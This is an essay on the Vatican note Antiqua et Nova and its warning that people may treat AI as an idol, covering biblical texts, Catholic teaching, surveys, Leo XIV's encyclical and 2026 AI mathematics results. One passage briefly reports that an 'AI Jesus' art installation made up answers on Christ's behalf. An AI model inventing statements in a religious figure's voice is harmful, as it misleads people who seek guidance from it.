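# Antiqua et Nova on AI, idolatry and humanity's relationship with God

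## The note and the biblical critique of idols

*Antiqua et Nova* is a Vatican document on how artificial intelligence (AI) differs from human intelligence and how people should use AI. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education published it on 28 January 2025. Dicasteries are departments of the pope's central administration. The first is responsible for Catholic doctrine, and the second for schools, universities and the Church's dealings with the arts and sciences. The document is a "note", a fairly modest class of Vatican text, and has 117 numbered paragraphs. Its title comes from its opening words, "ancient and new", which allude to Matthew 13:52, where Jesus speaks of a householder who brings new and old things out of his store.

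In four paragraphs near the end, *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people may come to put AI in the place of God, and it calls this idolatry. It bases this charge on biblical texts about statues and on a claim about what human intelligence is.

### Origin and authority

Pope Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025, two weeks before it came out. The heads of the two departments, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it, according to Catholic News Service's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. They meant it first for the people who hand on the faith (parents, teachers, pastors, bishops) and then for anyone who agrees that technology should serve human beings.

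Gerard O'Connell, Vatican correspondent of the Catholic magazine America, thought *Antiqua et Nova* said little that was new and mainly collected earlier teaching. Its 215 footnotes support his view, since they cite Francis repeatedly. *AI and the Vatican* notes that in recent decades the doctrinal department has mostly used its notes to correct errors or defend truths under challenge, whereas this one is meant to guide both believers and non-believers.

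*Donum Veritatis* (1990) sets out how much weight a Catholic should give such a text. It is an instruction from the same doctrinal department, then called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. Documents of that department which the pope expressly approves share in his "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching as distinct from the rare infallible definition. The Congregation asks for the assent of faith where the Church solemnly declares that God has revealed something, and for "religious submission of will and intellect" where it teaches without meaning to settle a matter for good. *Antiqua et Nova* calls for the second response. The Congregation also concedes that some interventions mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that only time may separate them. That distinction matters for a document about AI, because a statement about what machines cannot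 yet do may be outdated in a year, while the ban on idols is among the most settled Catholic teachings.

An encyclical is a teaching letter that a pope issues in his own name, and it carries more authority than a note from a department. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the new encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) counts five chapters and 245 numbered points in it.

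### Where the passage stands

Antiqua et Nova has six parts. The first is an introduction, and the next three cover what AI is (part II), what the Christian tradition means by intelligence (part III) and how ethics should guide the technology (part IV). Part V covers ten topics, including work, healthcare, education, surveillance and war. The last of the ten is "AI and Our Relationship with God" (paragraphs 104 to 107). Part VI, "Concluding Reflections", covers paragraphs 108 to 117.

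In the four paragraphs on God, the dicasteries observe that some people now look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, and warn that putting a human artifact in God's place is idolatry. They describe AI as "a pale reflection of humanity" and then turn to the human heart as the place where a person meets God. In the next ten paragraphs, they ask for responsibility to grow along with technical power. They want everyone, from individual users to international bodies, to judge each application of AI by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. They insist, with the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, that nobody may shift moral responsibility onto a machine. They close by recommending what Francis called "wisdom of the heart" as the guide for all of this.

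### Two meanings of intelligence

Antiqua et Nova bases its warning about idols on an earlier premise, that the word "intelligence" covers two different things. AI research understands intelligence functionally: a system is intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. The computer scientist John McCarthy established this approach when he organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. He defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The Turing Test also judges only behaviour, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's.

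*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. It follows the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing step-by-step reasoning (*ratio*) from the direct grasp of a truth (*intellectus*), and treats both as operations of one intelligence. People have bodies and learn through their senses, their emotions and other people. The document's examples of experiences that can teach us something are an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset. People also seek truth and goodness for their own sake, and believers seek God. AI computes over data and lacks this kind of life. Paragraph 35 therefore concludes that people should regard AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

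Antiqua et Nova makes some claims about the current state of AI and others that would hold however far the technology advanced. Paragraph 32, for example, says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. A footnote to paragraph 10 goes further. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human intelligence, and says that even if AGI appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". On this view, better performance would not close the gap between AI and human intelligence. Readers who believe that a mind is simply a set of functions will not accept this, and the note offers them little beyond the philosophical and theological picture of the person in part III.

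That picture draws on Genesis 1:27, where God creates human beings in his own image. The dicasteries count intelligence as an essential aspect of this likeness, and they think people live it out by cultivating and looking after the world, including through science and engineering. But paragraph 34 bases a person's worth on being created in God's image, not on any skill, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man all have it in full. If worth depended on performance, a machine that outperformed people would be worth more than they are. On this account, intelligence doesn't make cleverer people more like God or give a clever machine any share in the image.

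The Hebrew noun for "image" in Genesis 1:27, *tselem*, is also the noun for the cast idols that the Israelites must destroy in Numbers 33:52. In Genesis God makes a living image, but in the texts that follow people make the images.

### The passages on idols

The first three references in the note are to Exodus. At Mount Sinai, God gives Israel the Ten Commandments, and in 20:4 he forbids the people to make a carved image of anything in the sky, on the earth or in the water. They break the rule while Moses is still up the mountain. He has been gone so long that they do not know what has become of him, and in 32:1-5 they ask his brother Aaron for gods to go ahead of them. Aaron collects their gold earrings, casts a calf and builds an altar in front of it. He then announces a feast to the LORD, Israel's own God, so the people may well have seen the calf as a help in worshipping him and not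 as a rival. The calf still breaks the commandment, and when God renews the covenant he repeats the ban, this time against gods of cast metal (34:17). The story is about people who want something they can see to lead them and make it out of their own jewellery, not about the calf's lack of power.

Psalm 115, by contrast, criticizes idols for what they cannot do. Other nations taunt Israel, whose God has no statue, by asking where he is. The psalmist replies that he is in heaven and does as he pleases, while the nations' gods are silver and gold, the work of human hands. Their statues have mouths, eyes and ears, but they are mute, blind and deaf. Verse 8, which *Antiqua et Nova* omits, adds that people who make such things become like them. A machine that talks poses more difficulty for this psalm than for any other text on the list. *Antiqua et Nova* addresses the difficulty by warning that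 an idol that can speak, or seem to, may be more seductive than a mute one.

Antiqua et Nova cites Revelation 13:15 for a speaking idol. John, who wrote the book for churches in what is now western Turkey, sees a beast that the world worships and a second beast that performs wonders on its behalf. The second beast tells people to make a statue of the first, gives the statue breath so that it can talk, and causes the death of everyone who refuses to worship the statue. Most scholars read the scene as an attack on the cult of the Roman emperors. The statue's speech is part of a deception backed by a persecuting power, not a sign of divinity. The dicasteries give the reference without comment, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they identify AI with the beast's statue.

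Catholics and Orthodox Christians count the Book of Wisdom as Scripture, but Jews and most Protestants do not, so many readers know it less well. Its author, a Greek-speaking Jew who probably lived in Alexandria around the turn of the era, spends chapters 13 to 15 ridiculing idol-making as a trade. A woodcutter makes a useful vessel, burns the offcuts to cook his dinner, and carves a god from a piece that was good for nothing else. A potter shapes dishes and gods from the same clay. The dicasteries quote the two verses (15:16-17) that explain why the trade must fail. The craftsman's own spirit is "borrowed" from God, so he has no life to pass on and whatever he makes is dead. He ranks above the idol he worships because he, at least, has lived. Finer workmanship would not weaken this argument, but the argument does require the idol to be lifeless, and applying it to AI, as the dicasteries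 do, requires AI to be lifeless too.

Paul reaches a similar conclusion from other premises in Acts 17. Upset to find Athens full of idols, he speaks before the Areopagus, the old city council, to listeners who include Epicurean and Stoic philosophers. Quoting Moses would not persuade them, so he begins with an altar he has seen, dedicated to an unknown god, and a line of Greek poetry that calls human beings God's offspring. If living people are God's offspring, he argues in verse 29, God cannot be like lifeless gold, silver or stone shaped by human skill. *Antiqua et Nova* takes the phrase "the imprint of human art and ingenuity" from this verse, where Paul uses it to explain what God cannot be like, and applies it to AI to identify it as something people made.

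Two further references come much earlier, in paragraph 63, under the topic of human relationships. Psalm 106 is a long confession of Israel's failures, and verse 20 says that in worshipping the calf, the people exchanged their glory, meaning God, for the image of an ox that eats grass. Paul borrows this wording in Romans 1:22-23 and applies it beyond Israel. He writes that people who claimed to be wise became fools and exchanged the glory of the immortal God for images of mortal men, birds, animals and reptiles.

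Antiqua et Nova applies this exchange, a little surprisingly, to lonely people who turn to AI for company. Paragraph 63 warns that if we replace relationships "with God and with others" with interactions with technology, we risk putting "a lifeless image" where a real relationship should be. A man who chats to a program every evening instead of ringing his sister need not be worshipping anything. The note extends the language of idols from the loss of God to the loss of other people.

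### Idolatry without statues

Catholic teaching had already broadened the meaning of "idolatry". Catholic Online's *Idolatry* explains that the word comes from the Greek *eidololatria* and at first meant the divine worship of an image. It later came to cover divine worship of anyone or anything except the true God. Aquinas classed idolatry as a kind of superstition, by which he meant honouring as divine what is not God, or honouring God in the wrong way.

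Paragraph 2113 of the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, defines idolatry more broadly still. Idolatry "consists in divinizing what is not God", and a person commits it by revering any created thing in God's place. The examples given are gods, demons, power, pleasure, race, ancestors, the state and money, followed by "etc." On money, the paragraph cites Jesus's saying that nobody can serve both God and mammon, an old word for wealth. It also mentions the martyrs who died because they would not adore "the Beast" of Revelation, or even pretend to.

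On this definition, idolatry means giving a created thing the honour, trust or devotion that believers owe to God alone, even without an altar or prayer. Money and states are therefore not idols in themselves, and there is room for religious art. Catholics kneel in front of crucifixes and statues of saints, which can look like what Exodus forbids. Honour given to an idol goes no further than the object, but the US bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says in paragraph 2132 that honour given to an image passes through it to the person it portrays.

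This definition is so broad that its "etc." could cover almost anything people care about too much. But heavy use of a tool is not necessarily worship of it. Anyone who calls a particular use of AI idolatrous has to show that AI has taken God's place in someone's life, which is harder than showing that the person uses it often. The Catechism also presupposes, in paragraph 2114, that human beings have an innate religious sense, which idolatry perverts by directing it at the wrong object. Antiqua et Nova relies on the same idea in paragraph 104, when it refers to longings that only communion with God can truly satisfy. An atheist can accept most of what the psalmist says about statues and still reject this idea.

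## AI as a substitute for God

Paragraph 104 of *Antiqua et Nova* starts with control, not worship. The two dicasteries observe that people are handing the management of the world's resources over to machines, and that some scientists and futurists expect unimaginable advances from AGI. Only then do they come to the search for meaning. Together with paragraph 105, this gives an argument in five steps:

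1. Some people look to AI for meaning, or treat it as an "Other" greater than themselves with which to share their lives and responsibilities.
2. Only communion with God can satisfy the longing that sends them there.
3. Putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry.
4. AI is a more tempting idol than a statue, because it speaks or seems to.
5. People who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and they become slaves of their own work.

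*Antiqua et Nova* supports its claim about longing with a footnote to the opening of Augustine's *Confessions*, written around the year 400, where he tells God that our heart is restless until it rests in him. If Augustine is right, AI fails to satisfy people because it is the wrong kind of thing, and a better model would fail too. This is hard to test. If a woman says that talking to a chatbot has given her life a purpose, the dicasteries can reply that her longing remains, because they wrote that only God can "truly" satisfy it.

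Antiqua et Nova calls substituting AI for God idolatry, which adds little to the Catechism's definition. (The English text mistakenly condemns "substituting God for an artifact", which strictly means putting God in the artifact's place.) The claim that people really do give AI this place needs evidence, but Antiqua et Nova claims very little on this point. It says that "some are tempted", which would be true if only a handful of people were, and that humanity "risks" creating a substitute for God.

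The temptation to treat AI as a substitute for God is much the same whether AI really speaks or only seems to. Someone who prayed to a statue had to imagine the reply or get it from a priest, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds, at any hour, about the user's own problems, such as a divorce. These replies can feed the temptation, but unlike a statue, a chatbot can also weaken it by pointing out that it is a computer program and suggesting that the user see a priest.

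*AI stumbles on questions of faith* (Axios, 2026) reports on three studies by a group of universities, which found that AI systems tend to leave out religious perspectives when people ask for help with sensitive matters. The systems also steered people who asked about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. Neither finding shows a chatbot posing as a god. But when someone brings his guilt to a chatbot and gets advice that doesn't mention God, the conversation might once have been a prayer or a confession, and God is now absent from it even though nobody decided to leave him out.

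### From worshipping AI to worshipping humanity

*Antiqua et Nova* concludes that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself". AI is made by humans and trained on human material, so according to the document, anyone who worships it is worshipping human work. To support its claim that this leads to enslavement, the document cites John Paul II's encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), which is about economic development in rich and poor countries.

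In paragraph 28, the quoted passage, John Paul writes that the benefits of science and technology, "including the computer sciences", do not free people from every form of slavery. Unless a moral understanding guides them, the resources at man's disposal turn against him. His main example is consumerism, in which people who own more want more, throw away things that still work, and become slaves of possession while their deeper aspirations go unmet. His remedy, in paragraph 29, is to keep using created things but subordinate their use to man's likeness to God. In paragraph 37 he names two attitudes he considers typical of the age, an all-consuming desire for profit and a thirst for power, each pursued "at any price". Behind decisions that look purely economic or political, he finds "real forms of idolatry: of money, ideology, class, technology".

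The footnote to John Paul II supports calling technology an idol and the claim that people can become slaves of what they make, but it does not really support the claim that humanity worships itself. His idols are things like money and class. He comes closest in a remark about "the absolutizing of human attitudes", and *Antiqua et Nova* seems to have added the rest of that claim.

The dicasteries' addition appears to contradict what comes just before it, because people cannot meet an "Other" greater than themselves in AI if AI only reflects humanity. The best reply is that the dicasteries wrote of a "perceived" Other. AI can seem to the user to be someone else even if it is only a reflection, just as a hiker who shouts across a valley can mistake the echo for a stranger's answer.

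That removes the contradiction but leaves another problem. The hiker admires a stranger, not himself, and a man who prays to a wooden statue does not worship the carpenter. Worship depends at least partly on what the worshipper has in mind. The claim is stronger if it concerns authority rather than feelings. When people obey AI as if it were divine, they give authority to something that other people designed, and in practice to the few companies that train it. John Paul defines the thirst for power as a wish to impose one's will on others, and that motive fits this reading better than self-love does. "Enslaved to its own work" would then mean that most of humanity depends on what a small part of it has built.

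Non-believers can agree that some people look for meaning in AI, that its fluent speech makes it seductive and that people can become dependent on their own inventions. They cannot agree that only God satisfies the longing for meaning, or that AI could take the place of a God they think does not exist. They may also take the point about self-worship further than the dicasteries intend. The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued in 1841 that God is a projection of human qualities, which would make all worship humanity's worship of itself. The dicasteries can answer that God made people, whereas people made AI, but Feuerbach's followers deny that God made people.

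In paragraph 38, John Paul seeks common ground with people without explicit faith, hoping they will see that the obstacles to development include attitudes that human beings turn into absolute values. A secular version of the warning about AI could be that nobody should trust a tool without limit. That would keep much of the practical advice but leave out Augustine's cure for restlessness, which is to rest in God.

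### Four cases

A woman who asks a chatbot to explain Psalm 22 before she prays it is using AI as she would use a printed commentary. It has not taken God's place, since she is consulting it in order to speak to God. The chatbot may get the psalm wrong (*Antiqua et Nova* points out that AI is fallible), but a mistake would not make it an idol. Her case would be different if she asked the chatbot whether God had forgiven her and treated the answer as final.

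A lonely man who takes every decision to a chatbot comes closer to what the dicasteries describe, because he shares both his existence and his responsibilities with it. Reliance alone is not worship, since people can lean too much on a doctor or a mother without idolizing them, but some kinds of trust have no limit. If the man asks the chatbot what to cook and which bus to catch, he is dependent, perhaps unhealthily, and the warning in paragraph 63 about a "lifeless image" is enough to cover his case. If he would act against his own conscience because the chatbot told him to, he is obeying it in a way that a Catholic would refuse to obey a doctor or a bishop. Paragraph 107 describes the heart as the place where people "decide their own destiny in the sight of God", and the charge of idolatry fits him once he has handed that kind of decision to the chatbot.

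Paragraph 9 of *Antiqua et Nova* mentions people who hope that AGI will contribute to "super-longevity" through biotechnology. A futurist who expects AGI to end death can object that he is making a forecast, and that getting it wrong would not be a sin against God. This seems right, if incomplete. An oncologist who uses AI to look for drugs also expects fewer deaths, and *Antiqua et Nova* says that the Church supports genuine scientific progress.

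For a futurist, the hope that AGI will end death can be more than a prediction. It can also shape what he devotes his life to and how he deals with his fear of dying. One test is how he reacts to bad news, and whether he would accept a delay to AGI for any reason, such as other people's safety. If he would not, he wants AGI "at any price" in John Paul II's sense. Christians also hope for an end to death, but from a different source. John Paul II cites St. Paul's promise that the mortal body will put on immortality.

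In a footnote to paragraph 9, Antiqua et Nova criticises transhumanists, who want technology to overcome humanity's biological limits, and posthumanists, who think such changes will leave us no longer truly human. It argues that both treat the body as an obstacle. This criticism is separate from the charge of idolatry, and it hardly applies to futurists who value their bodies and want to preserve them.

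The last case involves explicit worship of AI, at least on paper. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Christianity Today quotes its US tax papers, which list the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" among its activities. A 2017 article in Wired brought the church to public notice. It dissolved at the end of 2020, as Axios reported in *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski later revived it, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023).

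The tax papers also refer to the Godhead's "realization", so the members were to help bring about the god they meant to worship, much like the woodcutter in the Book of Wisdom who carves his god and then prays to it. The revived church sounds milder. Its founder speaks of building a spiritual connection between humans and AI. He claims "a couple thousand people", which would have made Way of the Future about as big as one large parish in 2023.

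### How many people turn to AI for this

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues surveyed 5,023 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 73% thought AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God. About two-thirds wanted it kept out of judging whether two people could fall in love, while 46% would give it at least a small role in supporting people's mental health.

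The American polling company Barna asked about trust instead and got a warmer response. It surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the next month. In *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), it reported that 30% of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's. The share was 34% among practising Christians and 44% among millennials. Some of its other findings come closer to the dicasteries' subject:

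| Barna's question | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Worry about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Pew asked what AI should do in society and Barna asked what people would personally trust. Most people in a country can want AI kept out of religion while a large minority would still listen to it. Pew's sample is stronger because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, while Barna filled quotas online. Barna also produced its research in partnership with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches.

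Trusting AI in principle is also different from using it. Barna found that only about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. Such questions were far less common than looking things up or getting help with writing. Much of this use resembles that of the woman with her psalm. Roughly four in ten practising Christians told Barna that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth, and 41% of pastors used it to prepare Bible studies.

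None of these questions measures idolatry. The one about a replacement for God comes closest, but it measures people's fears, presumably mostly about others. Still, 54% is a high figure for trusting AI's advice on meaning, and it makes the dicasteries' claim that "some" people turn to AI for this look cautious.

*Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (Church Times, 2025) describes an "AI Jesus" in an art installation in a Swiss chapel. Visitors asked it in earnest about love, war and suffering. They may have been no more idolatrous than people who talk to a crucifix, although the AI also made up answers on Christ's behalf.

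### Whether loss of faith leads people to AI

The dicasteries also suggest a cause, writing that people turn to AI "as society drifts away from a connection with the transcendent". Several studies that looked for links between religion and AI give this idea little support.

The largest of these studies, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023), reverses the order and argues that automation makes people less religious. The researchers compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using each country's stock of industrial robots and surveys asking more than two million people whether religion was an important part of their daily life. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above the average) and barely changed in countries with few. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for wealth,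 population, mobile phones and access to electricity. They found a similar link across 110 US metropolitan areas.

Jackson and colleagues also followed 69,021 New Zealanders over eleven years to see whether people in jobs more exposed to AI lost their belief in God. Those one standard deviation above the average in exposure were 45% less likely to believe than those at the average, according to Big Think's *A surprising explanation for the global decline of religion*. Among 238 employees of one organisation in Indonesia, greater exposure to AI was also associated with declining belief. These four studies are correlational, so something else about robot-rich countries or AI-exposed jobs could explain the pattern. A fifth study tested experimentally whether learning about automation weakens religious conviction more than learning about equally impressive science, and the researchers report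 that the results supported their hypothesis.

Their explanation is that people pray partly for help with practical problems, such as illness or lack of money, and may pray less once technology seems able to solve them. The researchers distinguish this help from the meaning that people also find in religion. The dicasteries wrote about meaning, and factory robots in South Korea do not offer people that kind of fulfilment. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they cannot show people turning to chatbots for anything. The dicasteries might find more support in some earlier research that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which people associated robots and AI with gods more than with humans.

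*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants, in which people who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI, on matters from food to mutual funds and dental procedures. If people turned to AI because they had lost sight of God, reminders of God might be expected to have the opposite effect. One proposed reason for the result is that thinking about God reminds people how small human beings are, which makes a human adviser less impressive.

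The result has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, but not the other three. They followed the original procedures closely and found no effect statistically different from zero. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps a register of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. In *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024), Karataş and Cutright pointed to how well participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. For now, it would be unwise to use the effect to argue for or against the dicasteries.

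Evidence on how people's religiosity relates to their views of AI is mixed. *God or the machine* (2026) presents two studies, including one of 411 religious Americans, that link higher religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI. This fits the dicasteries' argument a little better, since it suggests that less devout people are more open to the technology. But Barna found that 44% of practising Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 29% of non-practising ones, and that practising Christians also trust it more in almost every area. One would expect the reverse if drifting from God were the main reason people trust AI with questions of meaning.

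AI may even lead some people to Christianity. *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (Religion Watch, 2026) relays a report that rank-and-file technology workers are taking up the faith, partly for company and networking and partly because AI has raised questions they want answered. This is journalism about one unusual place, but it fits Augustine's account of restlessness rather well, since some of the people who know AI best are turning to Christianity rather than to AI.

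### Babel and profit in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's encyclical keeps the language of idolatry but shifts the emphasis from the person who treats AI as an Other, described in *Antiqua et Nova*, to the Tower of Babel, the "idolatry of profit" and the hope that technology will save us (encyclical, paragraphs 7 to 10, 117 and 126 to 128).

In Genesis 11, people who share one language start to build a city and a tower that will reach the sky, because they want to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. The builders' fault is seeking fame through the tower, not worshipping it, so Babel is a better text than any of the passages about statues for the claim that humanity exalts itself. The builders also work together, so the story applies more easily to an industry than to a lonely man using a chatbot.

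The idolatry of profit takes up money, the first item in John Paul's list, and shifts the blame from the user who confides in a machine at night to the companies that built it and their investors, who may be pursuing profit. The hope of salvation by technology belongs to futurists, and Leo can criticise it without showing that anyone prays to a computer. Axios's summary of the encyclical's warnings listed the erosion of human judgment, deeper inequality and easier wars. An atheist could share all three concerns, and could also object to pursuing profit above all else, without deciding whether the human heart is restless for God.

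## AI as a pale reflection of humanity

*Antiqua et Nova* explains in paragraph 105 why putting AI in God's place overrates it. The document calls AI "but a pale reflection of humanity" because human minds crafted it, it was trained on human-generated material, it responds to human input, and human labour sustains it. The document also says that AI cannot possess many of the capabilities specific to human life and that it makes mistakes. In paragraph 106, it concludes that nobody should ascribe "undue worth" to AI.

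All this is hard to dispute as a description of an ordinary chatbot. Engineers design the network and its training procedure. People wrote most of the training text, from novels to repair manuals. The chatbot does nothing until somebody types, and it depends on electricians, chip-makers and the workers who rate its answers. The implications of these facts are less clear.

### What the four grounds prove

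Antiqua et Nova describes AI as made by human minds, trained on human material, responsive to human input and sustained by human labor. Any one of these is enough to prove that AI is not God, because Christians believe that nobody made God, that he learned nothing from anyone, that he needs no prompting and that nothing keeps him in existence. A single mistake by an AI would also prove it. A far more powerful AI would fail the same test, so this part of the argument should not go out of date.

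It is much harder to conclude from the same facts that AI is less than a human being, because people also need others to teach, prompt and sustain them, and this does not make them lesser. A four-year-old girl learned to talk from human speech, responds to what people tell her, makes mistakes and would not survive long without her parents' labour. A man on a ventilator depends on nurses and the electricity supply, yet by the reasoning of paragraph 34 he has the same dignity as his doctors.

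The claim that human minds crafted AI is the only one that distinguishes it from the girl. Her parents did not design her, and Catholics believe that God creates each human soul directly, so she is not her parents' product. Antiqua et Nova describes AI in paragraph 35 as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. If AI were an artificial form of intelligence, it would belong to the same class as human intelligence, and people could reasonably rank the two by ability. As a product, it belongs with sonnets and bridges, which people do not rank against their makers by intelligence.

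Products often outdo their makers, though, as a crane lifts more than the people who built it. Antiqua et Nova takes its reason for still ranking the maker higher from Wisdom 15, which places a living craftsman above a lifeless idol, whatever either can do. The word "pale" therefore depends less on the four grounds than on the additional claim that AI lacks many capabilities specific to human life. Elsewhere, the document says these include bodily experience, real empathy and openness to truth and goodness.

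### Self-taught and cultivated systems

Some AI systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and random moves. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Developers of language models now use related methods. They give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it towards whatever worked. They also train models on text that other models have written.

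Antiqua et Nova is more careful in paragraph 31, which says that the training data "include" recorded human experiences and knowledge. Human influence is less direct in these newer methods, but it does not disappear. People invented Go and decided what counts as winning, and a model that writes training text for another model usually learned from people. Paragraph 45 makes a more defensible claim, that AI systems may follow paths humans cannot reconstruct but ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned. The phrase "human-generated material" fits AlphaGo Zero if it covers goals and rules as well as examples. However, it is odd to call that program a reflection of human play when professional players have studied its moves to improve their own.

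In the same paragraph, the dicasteries worry that people may lose some control over AI as it learns more independently. "Responsive to human input" therefore describes how AI works now but doesn't guarantee that it will stay that way. The Protestant theologian Karl Barth had a similar worry about technology in general. Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) explain in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* that he included it among the "masterless powers", which come from humans but become nearly independent and impose themselves on humanity.

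Leo XIV complicates the claim that human minds "crafted" AI. In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that AI is more "cultivated" than "built". The developers of a neural network choose its general layout, its data and a measure of success, and then an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve. Developers don't directly program abilities such as translating Portuguese, so they have to test the finished system to find out what it can do.

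Leo's wording slightly weakens the comparison with idols. The woodcutter in the Book of Wisdom knows his god thoroughly because he carved it, whereas a wine-grower does not know his vines that well, and vines are alive. The same book (13:1-9) is gentler with people who worship fire, wind or stars than with those who worship things they made, because the star-worshippers may have gone astray while looking for God. Someone in awe of a system that its own developers cannot fully explain is somewhat closer to the star-worshippers, though still wrong in the author's view, since God made the stars too. The wine is still the wine-grower's product because he planted the slope and pruned the vines, even though he did not design the grape. "Product of human intelligence" therefore fits a cultivated system better than "crafted by human minds" does.

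### Worse performance or a lesser kind of thing

Calling AI a "pale reflection" of humanity could mean that AI does what people do but less well. It could also mean that AI is a lesser kind of thing than a person however well it performs, as a portrait is less than its sitter even if it is better looking.

*Antiqua et Nova* cannot be relying on the photocopy reading, in which AI is a poorer version of human ability, because paragraph 3 says that AI generates new works with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses what humans can do". Footnote 10 calls even a seemingly intelligent AGI merely functional, so the argument doesn't require AI to be bad at anything and needs only the portrait reading, in which AI resembles human intelligence but is a different kind of thing.

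Theologians who write about AI sometimes conflate the two readings. Amo Usanos and Farrugia adopt the distinction between weak and strong AI that the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980, but they explain it using the work of the theologian Ximian Xu. Xu treats weak AI as a powerful tool for limited tasks and equates strong AI with AGI, which would have human-level abilities across the board. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. A machine that matched people at every task would be strong AI for Xu, but Searle could still deny that it understood anything, a position that footnote 10 supports.

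Elsewhere, Antiqua et Nova comes close again to treating AI as an inferior copy of the human mind. Paragraph 32 says that AI's computational abilities are "only a fraction" of what the human mind can do, and footnote 12 says that human thought is a creative process that "eludes programming". Readers could easily take these remarks as predictions about what AI will fail to do, and such predictions did badly in 2026.

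### Two mathematical results from 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after the announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had finished his own checks, and he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that two independently written checking programs found no errors.

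Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released an answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are, roughly, well-behaved rules for moving the points of a space. The question is whether every such operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space keeps some subspace within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model built an operator that keeps no such subspace within itself. According to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers read the work, confirmed it and improved its presentation, and three separate checking programs accepted the proof.

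The photocopy reading is therefore false as a general claim. In at least part of mathematics, AI has done what the best human mathematicians had not managed in over a century and a half. Humans may not have been hopelessly far behind. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo attempting a different proof, but Masullo says it is far from ready.

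A narrower version of the photocopy reading might still be true. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Lean can test a proof, but no comparable program can test whether a woman should forgive her father. If AI remains weak at anything, moral judgement is a plausible candidate, although the fact that a skill is hard to measure does not show that AI lacks it.

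The human work in the Riemann proof gives some support to the word "reflection". Alpöge steered the search towards a promising setting, and the Lean files draw on published results, which Rubinstein has started to catalogue. But human mathematicians also draw on published results, and nobody calls their proofs pale for that reason. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Claude contributed ideas as well as routine steps, and Alpöge announced the result before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. The invariant subspace result fits the metaphor even less well, because a mirror shows only what is in front of it and no human had come up with the operator that the model built.

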